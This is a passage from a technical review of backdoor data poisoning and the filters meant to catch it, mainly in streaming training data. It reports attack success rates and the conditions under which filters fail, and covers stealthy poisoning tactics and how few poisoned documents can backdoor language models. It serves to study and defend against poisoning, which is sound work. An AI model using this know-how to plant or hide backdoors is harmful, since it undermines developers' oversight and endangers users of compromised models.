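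Qi and colleagues ran six ordinary attacks and two stealthy ones of their own, designed to reduce separation. One blended a faint image over the whole photograph, and the other used small patches. They tested the spectral filter, activation clustering, SPECTRE and SCAn, a 2021 filter that also looks for two groups within a class. They averaged three runs of each experiment. Where random changes to the training images affected a filter, they reported whichever result was better for the defender.

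| Attack | Success rate, no filter | Removed by activation clustering | Removed by spectral filter | Removed by SPECTRE | Success rate after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blended image | 89.0% | 0% | 53.8% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Varying trigger (Dynamic) | 97.5% | 30.6% | 87.8% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| Varying trigger (ISSBA) | 95.3% | 0% | 63.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
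| Clean-label | 93.6% | 33.3% | 94.4% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Trigger for one source class | 96.5% | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Stealthy blended image | 76.5% | 0% | 13.3% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Stealthy patch | 97.5% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 94.8% |

The contrast is clearest with SPECTRE, which removed at least 96% of the poison in every ordinary attack but almost none in the two stealthy ones. SCAn removed none of the stealthy poison, but it also missed the ordinary blended image. The clean-label attack was no harder for SPECTRE than a visible patch with wrong labels, which again shows that a filter can find poison a person would miss.

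The zeros for activation clustering are weaker evidence because the method also removed nothing in two of the ordinary attacks. A poison rate of 3% of a class is far below the 10% at which the method's inventors began testing.

The table also doesn't show that the spectral filter removed about the same share of the poison in the ISSBA attack and in the attack with one source class, leaving roughly 55 images each time. After retraining, the ISSBA attack succeeded 1.1% of the time and the other attack 96.4%. So the share of poison a filter removes doesn't determine whether the backdoor survives.

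To rule out the triggers themselves as the cause, Qi and colleagues compared each stealthy attack with an ordinary version that used the same triggers. SPECTRE removed 96.4% of the poison in the ordinary blended attack and 94.7% in the ordinary patch attack. The difference must come from how the stealthy attacks used the triggers.

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations of why a network's representations of poisoned and clean images normally separate. The first is that the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image, so the network represents it with an unusually strong signal. The second is that recognising a trigger is a different task from recognising birds, so the network need not represent the two kinds of image alike. The stealthy attacks weaken both effects by making the trigger an unreliable predictor of the label. The network then has to use the trigger together with the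 ordinary content of the image, which keeps the poisoned representations closer to the clean ones. The trigger also varies from one poisoned image to the next, so the poisoned representations scatter instead of forming a tight group.

Silhouette scores were between 0.26 and 0.47 for the ordinary attacks, but 0.11 and 0.09 for the stealthy ones. In the stealthy attacks, the two means are so close together that the separability lemma no longer guarantees anything.

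The attacker's choice of images also affects how well filters detect the poison. He, Xing and colleagues (2023) found in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* that typical members of a class tend to end up far from the target class once the trigger is added, while images that a network classifies with low confidence end up closer to it. Most experiments choose images at random, so they probably somewhat overstate how well the filters would work against a careful attacker.

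### What accuracy and loss reveal

Monitoring accuracy would have missed all eight attacks. Before any filtering, the poisoned networks classified between 91.5% and 92.1% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 92.0% for a clean network.

However, overlap in the representations can come with lower accuracy. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes an attacker who optimises the poisoned images directly so that their representations resemble clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 80.8% of the time, but accuracy was only 75.6%. The same kind of network reached 90.0% when the defender used a new training method, and a developer would notice that gap of 14 percentage points. The disguise also transferred poorly to a network trained without the attacker's objective, where the backdoor worked only 1.9% of the time.

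Loss is harder to interpret because it depends on which model computes it. Mislabelled poison had a high loss under the classifier that Turner and colleagues trained on trusted images. The same images can have a very low loss under a network that has learned the backdoor, because the trigger makes them easy to classify. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence from 2021, therefore sets aside the 1% of training examples with the lowest loss. When Qi and colleagues tested it, only 4.2% of the examples set aside were poisoned in the ordinary patch attack, 0.4% in the ordinary blended-image attack, and none in either stealthy attack. Picking examples at random would give about 0.3%, so loss was of little use even against an ordinary blended trigger.

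### The price of stealth

An attacker who hides the poison better usually gets a weaker backdoor. Qi and colleagues showed this in the blended attack by weakening the link between the trigger and the label to different degrees. With the link intact, the attack succeeded 89.0% of the time, but SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison. At the setting in the table, the attack succeeded 76.5% of the time and SPECTRE removed 6.9% of the poison. With a slightly weaker link, SPECTRE removed none. Weakening the link further only reduced the attack's success rate, to as low as 56.5%.

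A stealthy attack also needs the right number of poisoned images. With only 50, the stealthy blended attack succeeded 18.1% of the time. With about 1,000, both stealthy attacks became much easier to detect, because a pattern repeated that often leaves a strong signal whatever the attacker does. Using fewer poisoned images does not hide an ordinary attack. When Qi and colleagues cut the ordinary blended attack to 50 images, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them, and the success rate fell from 69.7% to 8.7%.

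Other invisible attacks also need a minimum amount of poison. In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, Hammoud and Ghanem (2021) hid a trigger in the fine wave patterns that make up an image. By standard measures of image quality, the poisoned images were almost identical to the originals. The attack succeeded 1.5% of the time with 0.1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, 72% with 0.2%, and 99% with 1%. The success rate of Souri and colleagues' attack rose more gradually, from 25% with 50 poisoned images to 85% with 500.

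A weak backdoor can make an attack seem stealthier than it is. If the network never learned the trigger, it will represent poisoned images much like clean ones, leaving little separation to measure. Tajalli and colleagues found this problem when they retested the stealthy patch. It had the least separation of all ten attacks, but its success rate reached 60% in only two of eight combinations of dataset and poison rate. In one of these, with 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it succeeded 92% of the time and had a silhouette score of 0.05. So poisoned and clean representations overlapped in at least one case where the backdoor worked, but an attacker can't count on getting both the overlap and a working backdoor.

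Narcissus, a clean-label attack, is a stronger example from the same experiments. With 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, it succeeded 98.9% of the time, and its silhouette score was −0.01, which means no measurable grouping. Nearly every pixel in its training images changed by the full 16 steps allowed, so a careful observer might notice some noise. With 2,500 poisoned images, the silhouette score rose to 0.49, so Narcissus, like the attacks of Qi and colleagues, blends in only when few images are poisoned.

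### How far the result extends

The stealthy attacks also worked on larger photographs. On Imagenette, a set of ten classes from the ImageNet collection, SPECTRE removed all the poison from two ordinary attacks and none from the two stealthy ones. The spectral filter removed 7% of the poison from one stealthy attack and 15% from the other.

The results on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, are less convincing. SPECTRE removed none of the stealthy poison there, but it also removed none in three of the four ordinary attacks, so its failure can't be attributed to stealth. The older spectral filter removed 43% of the poison in the stealthy blended attack and 74% in the stealthy patch attack. On CIFAR-10, the same filter removed more than half of the stealthy poison when Qi and colleagues switched to a different network design, VGG-16. An attacker who doesn't know which network the defender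 will train can't be sure how well the poison will blend in.

Defences that examine the finished model instead of the data have done better. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model and then trains the model to ignore it, reduced the success rate of the stealthy patch to 2.2%, though it barely affected the stealthy blended image. Xu and colleagues report that newer methods can remove the blended-image backdoor too. These defences help a developer who has time to inspect and repair a model before releasing it, but they don't restore the premise on which the data filters rest.

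Qi and colleagues used labels showing which images were poisoned to find the best dividing line between poisoned and clean images. The two groups still did not overlap completely, although they differed much less than in an ordinary attack. A better filter might find some of that difference without the labels. Qi and colleagues left open whether an attacker who controls only the data can remove it entirely.

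In all of these experiments, the filters had the complete dataset rather than a stream, a network trained on all of it, and a chance to retrain, yet they still missed most of the stealthy poison on CIFAR-10. Imperceptibility is therefore a separate difficulty from streaming. Poison that overlaps with clean data would still overlap with it if a defender stored the entire stream before filtering. Streaming makes even clearly separable poison harder to handle, because the defender has to find it before the model learns from it.

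## Why the filters need a model that has already learned the poison

The spectral filter and activation clustering can recognise a poisoned example only by using a network that has already trained on examples with the same trigger. The separation they look for between poisoned and clean examples is barely present in the raw data. It grows during training, because a network that can use the trigger to predict the label amplifies the trigger's effect.

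### How training makes the trigger stand out

The signal in raw pixels was too weak for the spectral filter, even when Tran and colleagues turned off the random flips and shifts normally applied to training images so that the trigger always appeared in the same place.

Activation clustering also needs a trained network. When Chen and colleagues clustered raw MNIST images with 10% poison, accuracy was only 59%, while a filter that flagged nothing would have scored 90%. A more informative measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are poisoned with the share of poisoned images that are flagged. Clustering the raw images gave an F1 score of 15.8%, compared with about 17% for flagging images by coin toss and nearly 100% for clustering the trained network's representations. Raw data contained a usable signal at 33% poison, where the F1 score rose to 86.4%, but few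 attackers could supply a third of a class.

A simple case shows where the amplification comes from. Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*, consider a linear classifier, which gives an image x a score w·x for each label, with a separate set of weights w per label, and picks the label with the highest score. Suppose it classifies every training image correctly by a margin of at least τ. If x is a plane, Δ is the trigger and the poisoned image has the label "bird", then

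(w_bird − w_plane)·(x + Δ) ≥ τ.

If the classifier also recognises the plane without the trigger by the same margin, then

(w_plane − w_bird)·x ≥ τ.

Adding the two gives

(w_bird − w_plane)·Δ ≥ 2τ.

Even a small trigger has to shift the scores by at least 2τ, enough to cancel the evidence for a plane and then favor the wrong label by τ. Before training, nothing makes a classifier give those few pixels so much weight. This argument is only suggestive for deep networks, and it doesn't cover clean-label poison, where the rest of the image already supports the label. But Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* that ordinary training gathered the poisoned images into their own cluster in both a wrong-label and a clean-label attack.

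Training doesn't always separate poisoned images clearly from clean ones. *FLARE* (2024) found that images poisoned with a subtle warping trigger and several target labels hardly separated from clean ones in most layers of the network. *FLARE* argues that earlier filters succeeded partly because the backdoors they were used against were easy to learn.

### What happens when a poisoned example arrives

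Suppose the first plane with a grey pixel arrives in a stream, labelled "bird". The current model hasn't learned to use the pixel, so it represents the image much like any other image of a plane. It may react to the wrong label, as the classifier that Turner and colleagues trained on trusted images sometimes did, but it can't react to the trigger. With clean-label poison, there is no wrong label to react to either.

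The example passes the filter, and the model's weights move slightly towards using the pixel. Later poisoned examples move them further. Eventually the trigger has enough influence for poisoned images to stand out, and the filter can begin to reject new ones. If the defender has stored the earlier examples, recomputing their representations with the current model may expose them too. Deleting them doesn't change the model, so the defender still has to retrain it or undo the updates.

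Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) write in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that backdoor examples "can only be identified when they are learned into the model". When they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, the loss on the poisoned images fell almost to zero within two passes through the data in six of nine attacks. Their defence uses this rapid drop to find suspects. Early in training, it pushes an example's loss back up whenever it falls below 0.5, then flags the examples whose loss stays lowest. By then the model has learned the backdoor, so a second phase raises the loss on the suspects to make the model unlearn it.

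Models take longer to learn smaller amounts of poison. When 3% of the devices in each round were dishonest, Wang, Hayase and colleagues found that a federated model reached 99% accuracy on handwritten digits while the attack success rate was still at most 1%. At 25%, the model learned the backdoor first. Adding poison slowly therefore delays both the working backdoor and the signal that the filter needs.

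The filter might still detect the poison before the backdoor becomes useful. The offline results are mixed. With 125 poisoned trucks, the backdoor usually worked, and SPECTRE found nearly all of the poison while the spectral filter found none. Those networks had finished training, so they are only a rough guide to a model that is still learning a trigger.

### Holding new data in quarantine

One workaround is to train a disposable trial model on new data before the deployed model trains on any of it. The trial model learns the trigger, the filter examines the trial model's representations, and the deployed model trains only on the data that pass the filter.

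Wang, Hayase and colleagues use a similar arrangement. One model trains on all the data, including the poison, and filtering starts only when its accuracy on the suspected target label has levelled off. A second model then trains on the filtered data. In a test where the data changed over time and 15% of devices were dishonest, a version that waited did better than one that filtered in every round. They attribute the difference to the wait, although the two versions also differed in how they retrained.

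An experiment with speech classifiers gives an idea of the delay. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained one classifier on 85,511 one-second recordings and another on filtered data. Training and testing both took about an hour on one older graphics card. If a voice assistant received that many labelled recordings a day and held each day's recordings until this work was finished, the first recording would wait 25 hours and the last would wait one, for an average of 13 hours. By comparison, the median delay in Yandex's music recommender is 45 minutes.

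An hour on one card costs little, but it is a lot of computing for so little data. If each of the two trainings makes 50 passes through the recordings and an ordinary update makes one, the quarantine multiplies the computing by about 100. That would be infeasible for a model that takes weeks to train, although starting from a copy of the current model would reduce the number of passes. Hourly batches would cut the average wait to a little over half an hour, but each trial model would train on only about a twenty-fourth of the day's poison, perhaps too little to learn the trigger.

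Even a long quarantine only restores the conditions of a fixed dataset, in which the older filters missed most of the stealthy poison on CIFAR-10. Newer filters do better. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs each example's representation as a mixture of trusted examples from the same class, then looks for a shift that many of the leftover differences share. It found 98.6% of the poison in the stealthy blended attack of Qi and colleagues, although with 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 instead of the original 150. The defender must still train a classifier on the untrusted data first and retrain from scratch afterwards. The filter also needs about 30 trusted examples per class, which a defender in a stream would have to keep up to date.

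Some systems can screen data on arrival without a trial model that has learned the poison. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) describes a group of models that checks incoming files before a malware detector trains on them. In tests, the group removed 95.6% of the most heavily altered poisoned files and kept 84.5% of the clean ones. However, the most damaging poisoned files were only lightly altered.

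### Rolling back and retraining

A defender who can't wait can let the model learn immediately, save copies of it, and return to an earlier copy if poison turns up. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, using a model that learned groups of image classes one after another. They saved the model before each group, trained it on the group, and measured how much the network's activations had changed. If the change exceeded a threshold set on an early, supposedly clean group, they restored the saved copy and skipped the whole group.

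The test caught 80% of attacks that corrupted every class in a group and 60% of those that corrupted half the classes. Only 8% of the groups were poisoned, so the overall accuracies of 92.3% and 86.2% imply that the test also flagged about 7% and 12% of the clean groups. About half of the discarded groups would therefore be clean in the first case, and more than two thirds in the second. These attacks used visible corruptions such as blur to lower the model's accuracy. A backdoor planted with a few inconspicuous examples would probably be harder to catch because it would change the activations much less.

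Finding the poison late matters less if the defender finds all of it, but retraining on data that still contains some can plant the backdoor again. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), retraining from scratch worked poorly when the defender had identified 80% of the poison or less, even if only 1% of the training data was poisoned. Schoepf and Foster (2024) report in *Potion* that full retraining corrected only 40.7% of the poison's effects when the defender had identified only part of the poison. Their method, which edits the trained model, corrected 93.7%.

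Editing the model this way, known as machine unlearning, could avoid the need to replay months of data from the stream, but it isn't yet dependable. Tests in *MUBox* (2025) assumed that the defender had already identified the poisoned data, and the results still varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved the model's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabeled examples, but not when unlearning 5,000.

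### Using representations from a separate model

A filter can examine each example as soon as it arrives if the representations come from a separate model that never learns the link between trigger and label. Self-supervised learning is one way to train such a model, because it uses no labels that could be linked to the trigger. A common method makes two altered versions of each image and trains the network to give them similar representations, while keeping those of different images apart. Huang and colleagues found that a network trained this way placed poisoned images beside clean images of their true class.

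A plane labelled "bird" therefore lies among planes, and the filter can compare its label with theirs. Wang, Karami and colleagues rejected CIFAR-10 images whose label differed from the most common label among their neighbours. They then gave the most clear-cut of the rejected images their neighbours' label and put them back into the training data. The table shows the attack success rates after retraining.

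| Trigger | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral filter | Neighbours' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern over the whole image | 99.9% | 100% | 97.4% | 2.6% |
| Small patch | 98.4% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Blended patch | 99.9% | 1.7% | 49.9% | 4.2% |
| Warped image | 67.6% | 68.9% | 63.5% | 3.6% |

The older filters did slightly better on the small patch but failed on both triggers that covered the whole image, even though they were given the target label. In the warping attack, the target class had as many poisoned images as clean ones, 5,000 of each, which breaks the filters' assumption that poison is a minority. The relabelling was essential to the new method. Against the small patch, filtering alone removed 97% of the poison, but the remaining 32 images were enough for the attack to succeed 68.9% of the time. Training the self-supervised network took 1,000 passes through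 the data, though the defender would need to train it only once if the network stayed fixed.

Thebaud and colleagues applied the same idea to speech. Their attacker added a quiet clap to 10% of the recordings in a class of miscellaneous words and labelled them "left". The defence trained a self-supervised model on all the recordings and grouped its representations into 1,000 clusters. It kept only the recordings with the most common label in their cluster. It then used these to find a projection that separated the classes better, and clustered again. This removed 99.7% of the poison and 5.5% of the clean recordings, and the attack success rate fell from 99.75% to 0.25%. The success rate was 99.26% after activation clustering and 99.51% after either the spectral filter or random deletion of 30% of the data.

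The comparison is weaker evidence against the older filters than it appears, because the poison was again not a minority of its class. The attacker added about 5,400 poisoned recordings to a class with 3,577 genuine ones.

When the clap was five times louder, the new defence removed only 0.02% of the poison, and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. The self-supervised model had probably begun to represent the clap itself. Recordings with a clap would then form their own clusters, where "left" was the most common label.

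This failure suggests that a separate model would barely represent an unfamiliar, imperceptible trigger. That helps a filter catch mislabelled poison, because the label still looks wrong, but it leaves almost nothing to detect in clean-label poison, where a bird with a faint trigger lies among other birds and has the same label. Huang and colleagues avoid relying on a filter alone by freezing the self-supervised network and training only a simple classifier on top of it. If the network doesn't represent the trigger, the classifier can't learn it. Freezing the network loses some accuracy, which they recover by training the whole network further on a filtered selection of labels. In a stream, a frozen network would also become outdated as the data changed.

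The separate model may itself contain a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) planted one by adding a patch to a small fraction of the unlabelled training images. A defender who trains the model on the incoming stream gives the attacker the same opportunity. Downloading a finished model avoids this, but its developer may have used poisoned data or planted a backdoor deliberately. *DEFUSE* (2026) treats both as common threats.

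## How much data a filter needs and how the poison is spread

A filter can fail even when the network reacts strongly to the trigger, because the filter also needs enough examples to distinguish the effect of the poison from chance. A window of a stream holds far fewer examples than a complete dataset. If ten classes are equally common, a window of the 1,000 most recent images includes only about 100 of each class, compared with 5,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set.

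### What a window can show

Let Δ be the difference between the clean and poisoned means. As in the proof of the separability lemma, poison at rate ε raises the variance along Δ by ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Suppose that the examples otherwise vary equally in all d directions, with variance σ². With unlimited data, any increase would make Δ the direction of greatest variance, and the spectral filter would find it.

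In a limited sample, chance also produces directions with high variance. If the defender picks one direction in advance, the variance of pure noise along it will be close to σ². But the spectral filter searches every direction for the largest variance, and in many dimensions some direction nearly always looks stretched. When n and d are both large, the largest variance in a sample of pure noise is close to

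σ²(1 + √(d/n))².

With 512 dimensions, the largest variance measured in any direction is 1.7σ² for 5,000 examples and 10.6σ² for 100. So in a window of 100 examples, some direction appears to have more than ten times its true variance, even without any poison.

The direction of greatest variance in the sample tells the defender something about Δ only if

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > σ²√(d/n).

This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. Below it, the largest variance in the sample is the same as for pure noise, and the filter finds a direction almost perpendicular to Δ. *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* says that "nothing can be estimated" in this case.

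The original proof is in Baik, Ben Arous and Péché's *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (circulated in 2004, published in 2005). It assumes independent samples of complex numbers that follow a bell curve, at least as many samples as dimensions, and the same true variance in all but a few directions. The paper only conjectures the threshold for real numbers. Baik and Silverstein's *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (2004) proves it for real numbers too, without requiring a bell curve and for any ratio of dimensions to samples. A window of 100 examples in 512 dimensions requires this more general result because it has fewer examples than dimensions.

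The model in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (Nadler, 2008) suits poisoning best. In it, each example is noise plus a random multiple of one fixed vector. The multiple can take just two values, one for clean examples and one for poisoned ones.

The table shows how far apart the clean and poisoned means must be before the filter's direction carries any information. The dimension counts come from three networks that Qi and colleagues tested.

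| Network (dimensions) | 5% poison, 100 examples | 5% poison, 1,000 examples | 5% poison, 5,000 examples | 0.5% poison, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (64) | 4.1σ | 2.3σ | 1.5σ | 4.8σ |
| VGG-16 (512) | 6.9σ | 3.9σ | 2.6σ | 8.0σ |
| MobileNet-V2 (1,280) | 8.7σ | 4.9σ | 3.3σ | 10.1σ |

The required gap shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The poison rate matters more. Reducing the rate from 5% to 0.5% roughly triples the required gap, a slightly larger increase than shrinking the window from 5,000 examples to 100 would cause.

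These gaps are much smaller than the 11σ that the separability lemma requires at 5% poison, because the lemma guarantees that most examples fall on the correct side of a cut-off. Tran and colleagues' finite-sample version requires 14σ and on the order of d log n/ε examples. For 512 dimensions and 5% poison, d/ε alone is 10,240, twice the size of a CIFAR-10 class, so a window of 100 examples is far too small for the guarantee to apply.

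The assumption of equal variance in every direction also favours the filter, since real representations vary more in some directions than in others. Whitening could correct for this, but a defender can't estimate the covariance of the clean data from such a small window. One hundred examples in 512 dimensions leave more than 400 directions in which the sample has no variance. SPECTRE avoids this by first keeping only a few high-variance directions, but in a small window chance may determine which directions those are.

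### From a direction to individual examples

Crossing the threshold doesn't mean that the filter can pick out the poisoned examples. Nadler gives a formula for how closely the filter's direction v matches the true direction. If s = ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²/σ² and c = d/n, the cosine of the angle between v and Δ satisfies

cos²θ = (s² − c)/(s² + cs).

With 5,000 examples in 512 dimensions and 5% poison, the threshold is a distance of 2.6σ between the means. If the means are 3σ apart, just above that threshold, the cosine between v and the difference in means is 0.60. The two groups are therefore 1.8σ apart along v and overlap heavily. If both follow a bell curve and the filter deletes the 7.5% of examples with the highest scores, it catches about 42% of the poison. About 145 of the 250 poisoned images remain, more than the 125 with which the one-pixel truck attack succeeded 63% of the time. If the means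 are 4σ apart, the cosine is 0.85 and the filter catches about 86% of the poison.

The formulas are less accurate when a window holds only a few poisoned examples. Windows of 100 examples that average five poisoned ones often contain three or eight, and the extra variance varies with that number. By Nadler's analysis, the typical fluctuation is about 40% of the extra variance, compared with 6% in a sample of 5,000. At a poison rate of 0.5%, about 61% of windows of 100 contain no poisoned examples.

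In a finite sample there is no exact threshold either. Nadler describes a sudden "loss of tracking", in which a chance direction overtakes the true one and the filter switches to a direction unrelated to the poison. In the example of 100 dots on a sheet of paper, the five poisoned dots were easy to find at a distance of ten standard deviations. With 512 dimensions instead of two, the formulas give a largest variance of 11.9σ² with the poison and 10.6σ² without it. The true direction has slightly more variance on average, but an unlucky sample could reverse the order.

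### The same poison, spread out or packed together

The poison rate of a whole stream is a poor predictor of the rate in any one window. Suppose a stream contains 100,000 examples with the same label, 1,000 of them poisoned, and a filter examines 1,000 examples at a time. A defender who knows the global rate is 1% expects 10 poisoned examples per window and deletes 1.5 times that number, the 15 highest-scoring examples. The table shows what happens in 512 dimensions when the poison is spread over different numbers of windows.

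| Windows that contain poison | Poison rate in those windows | Gap needed to find the direction | Most poison the filter can delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 8.5σ | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.8σ | 150 |
| 5 | 20% | 2.1σ | 75 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.7σ | 30 |

When the poison is spread evenly, the filter may delete enough examples but has trouble finding the poisoned ones. If it processed all 100,000 examples at once, the necessary gap would be only 2.7σ. Splitting them into windows triples that gap, even though the poison and the global rate stay the same.

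Packing the poison into a few windows makes its direction easier to find, but the filter then deletes too little. If the poison is packed into just two windows, the poisoned and clean examples also get similar scores, so the filter can't separate them. This probably happened when Tamang poisoned half of a class.

Activation clustering fails in these windows for a similar reason. The two clusters may match the clean and poisoned groups perfectly, but the rule that the smaller cluster is poison no longer helps. The version Qi and colleagues tested, like Tamang's, doesn't remove clusters larger than 35% of the class, so it would remove neither. Chen and colleagues' slower retraining test doesn't depend on cluster size and might still work, but new data would keep arriving during every extra training run.

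An attacker can't always choose how the poison is spread. Someone who controls one sensor among thousands can't fill half a window, but a dishonest supplier may provide everything in a window when the stream takes in data from one supplier at a time.

### Poisoning a single task

Pawlak and colleagues studied this situation in the 2025 work that also tested rolling a model back. Their model learns groups of classes in turn, and each group is a task. The attacker supplies the data for one task and can't see the model or any other task. Defences usually assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned, but Pawlak and colleagues argue that this assumption is unsafe here because an attacker could poison all of a small task.

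The experiment used CIFAR-10, divided into five tasks of two classes each. The "bait" attack applied a visible corruption, such as blur, to every image of one class in the third task and left the other class alone. The model could then tell the two classes apart by the corruption instead of learning what the objects looked like. The table compares Learning without Forgetting, a method meant to preserve what a model learned from earlier tasks without keeping the old images, with ordinary training on all the classes at once.

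| Change in final accuracy, in percentage points | Earlier classes | Poisoned task | Later classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes together | +0.4 | −47.4 | +0.3 |
| One task after another | −18.5 | −8.3 | −13.7 |

When the model trained on all the tasks together, the damage stayed within the poisoned task. When it trained on one task after another, poisoning a tenth of the data also made the model worse at classes the attacker never touched. During the poisoned task the model saw no clean images of the earlier classes, so nothing corrected the changes to its features. The size of the effect depends on the training method. With another method, elastic weight consolidation, the same attack lowered accuracy on earlier classes by 7.9 points and did not harm later ones.

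The attack needed a high poisoning rate within the affected classes. In similar tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, corrupting every image in half of a task's classes poisoned 5% of the full dataset. Corrupting only 80% of the images in those classes, or 4% of the dataset, was much less effective. The global rates were almost the same, but the stronger attack left no clean images in the affected classes.

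Any filter that compares the examples of a class with one another fails if every image in the class has the same corruption, because the corruption shifts the class mean but doesn't create two groups. A spectral filter would still delete the most unusual images, and activation clustering would still split the class in two, but neither would separate poisoned images from clean ones.

Checking accuracy may not help either. Without trusted test images, the defender has to hold out some of the new task's data for checking, and that data is corrupted too. Pawlak and colleagues found that accuracy on such data looked reasonable while accuracy on clean images was much lower.

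These attacks degrade a model in general, so they don't show that a backdoor would need a local rate this high. They also depend on the model having no access to old data. Pawlak and colleagues found that methods which store some earlier examples counter the attack, because training then resembles training on all classes together. But their attacker can poison only one task, so the stored examples are always clean, which might not be true in a real stream.

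### The cost of deleting from every window

A defender who worries about poison packed into a few windows could delete more from each window. In the stream of 100,000 examples, allowing for 10% poison in any window means deleting 150 examples from every window, or 15,000 in total, to remove at most 1,000 poisoned examples. Allowing for 50% would mean deleting three quarters of the stream.

When Qi and colleagues ran the spectral filter on CIFAR-10 without any poison, it deleted 15.0% of the images, and accuracy after retraining fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. The filter deletes that many images if it allows for 500 poisoned images in every class. SPECTRE deleted only 1.5%, because their version removes images only from the class with the most suspicious scores. This version misses any poison in a second class, and it still deletes some images when every class is clean.

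If the defender doesn't know which class the attacker has chosen, the loss of clean data grows with the number of classes. Qi and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of a dataset with 43 classes of German traffic signs in several attacks, and the spectral filter deleted about 18% of the clean images each time. When they raised the poison rate to 0.5%, it deleted about 25%.

A developer with a fixed dataset filters it once and can check whether accuracy has suffered. In a stream, the filter deletes a share of every window for as long as the system runs. It deletes the examples with the highest scores, which tend to be far from the class mean, such as birds in unusual poses, so the model would repeatedly miss the examples that might teach it the most. The defender could instead delete only when the largest variance in a window exceeds what clean data would produce, but this requires a reliable baseline,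 and clean data also change over time.

### A few hundred documents in a language model

The local rate can also be extremely low. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor language models of different sizes. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

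Larger models normally train on more text, so a fixed number of documents makes up a smaller share of it. Souly and colleagues used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter, so their largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as their smallest. Even so, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor in models of every size, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

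Souly and colleagues also trained models of the same size on different amounts of text, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered more than their share. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. One possible reason for the results across model sizes is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

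These findings come from backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and more complex backdoors may need more poison. In a separate test, backdoors planted during the main training did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, although other researchers have had mixed results.

At such low rates, the 6σ²/ε lemma offers no practical guarantee. If each document counts as one example and the whole training text as one class, the poisoned mean would have to be about 410σ from the clean mean for the smallest model and 1,900σ for the largest for the lemma to apply.

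The threshold for finding a direction is lower, but it also rises as the dataset grows. If k is the number of poisoned examples, then ε = k/n, and for small ε the condition becomes approximately

‖Δ‖ > σ(dn)^(1/4)/√k.

With k fixed, adding clean data makes the poison harder to find, even though the defender has a larger sample. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If every document were that long, the smallest model would have trained on about 7 million documents and the largest on about 155 million. In 512 dimensions, the required gap would rise from 16σ to 34σ. Souly and colleagues leave defences to future work, so it isn't clear whether the models' representations separate the poison from the clean data by that much.

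Filtering the stream in windows would not solve the problem. If a filter examined the largest model's documents 1,000 at a time, only about one window in 620 would contain any poisoned documents, and that window would almost always contain just one. A single document can't form a cluster, and any shared direction would appear only when the defender compared documents from many windows.

Spreading the poison out may also help the model learn it. Souly and colleagues tested this by further training a publicly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a new backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied how often batches contained poison and what share of each poisoned batch was poison. Again, the total number of poisoned examples mattered most, but the model needed more of them when they made up 25% or 50% of a batch than when they made up 10%. They suggest that a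 model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so putting many poisoned examples into one update wastes some of them.

However, the poison still worked when it was concentrated in a few batches. Another test used batches consisting entirely of poison, inserted at three different points in training. The backdoor worked well after four such batches, about 0.003% of the 143,000 in the full training run, regardless of how much clean data the model had already seen. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor only slowly.

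An attacker may succeed by spreading poison thinly or by concentrating it, and a filter set up for one pattern can easily miss the other. A defender who looks for half-poisoned windows won't notice one bad document in 600 windows. If the defender instead expects a global rate of 0.003%, the filter will delete almost nothing from a batch that is all poison.

### Filtering without storing the stream

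A filter could avoid some of these problems by combining evidence from many windows. This doesn't necessarily require much memory. The covariance matrix of a 512-dimensional representation has about 262,000 entries, which fit in about one megabyte. A defender can update the matrix with each new example and then discard the example.

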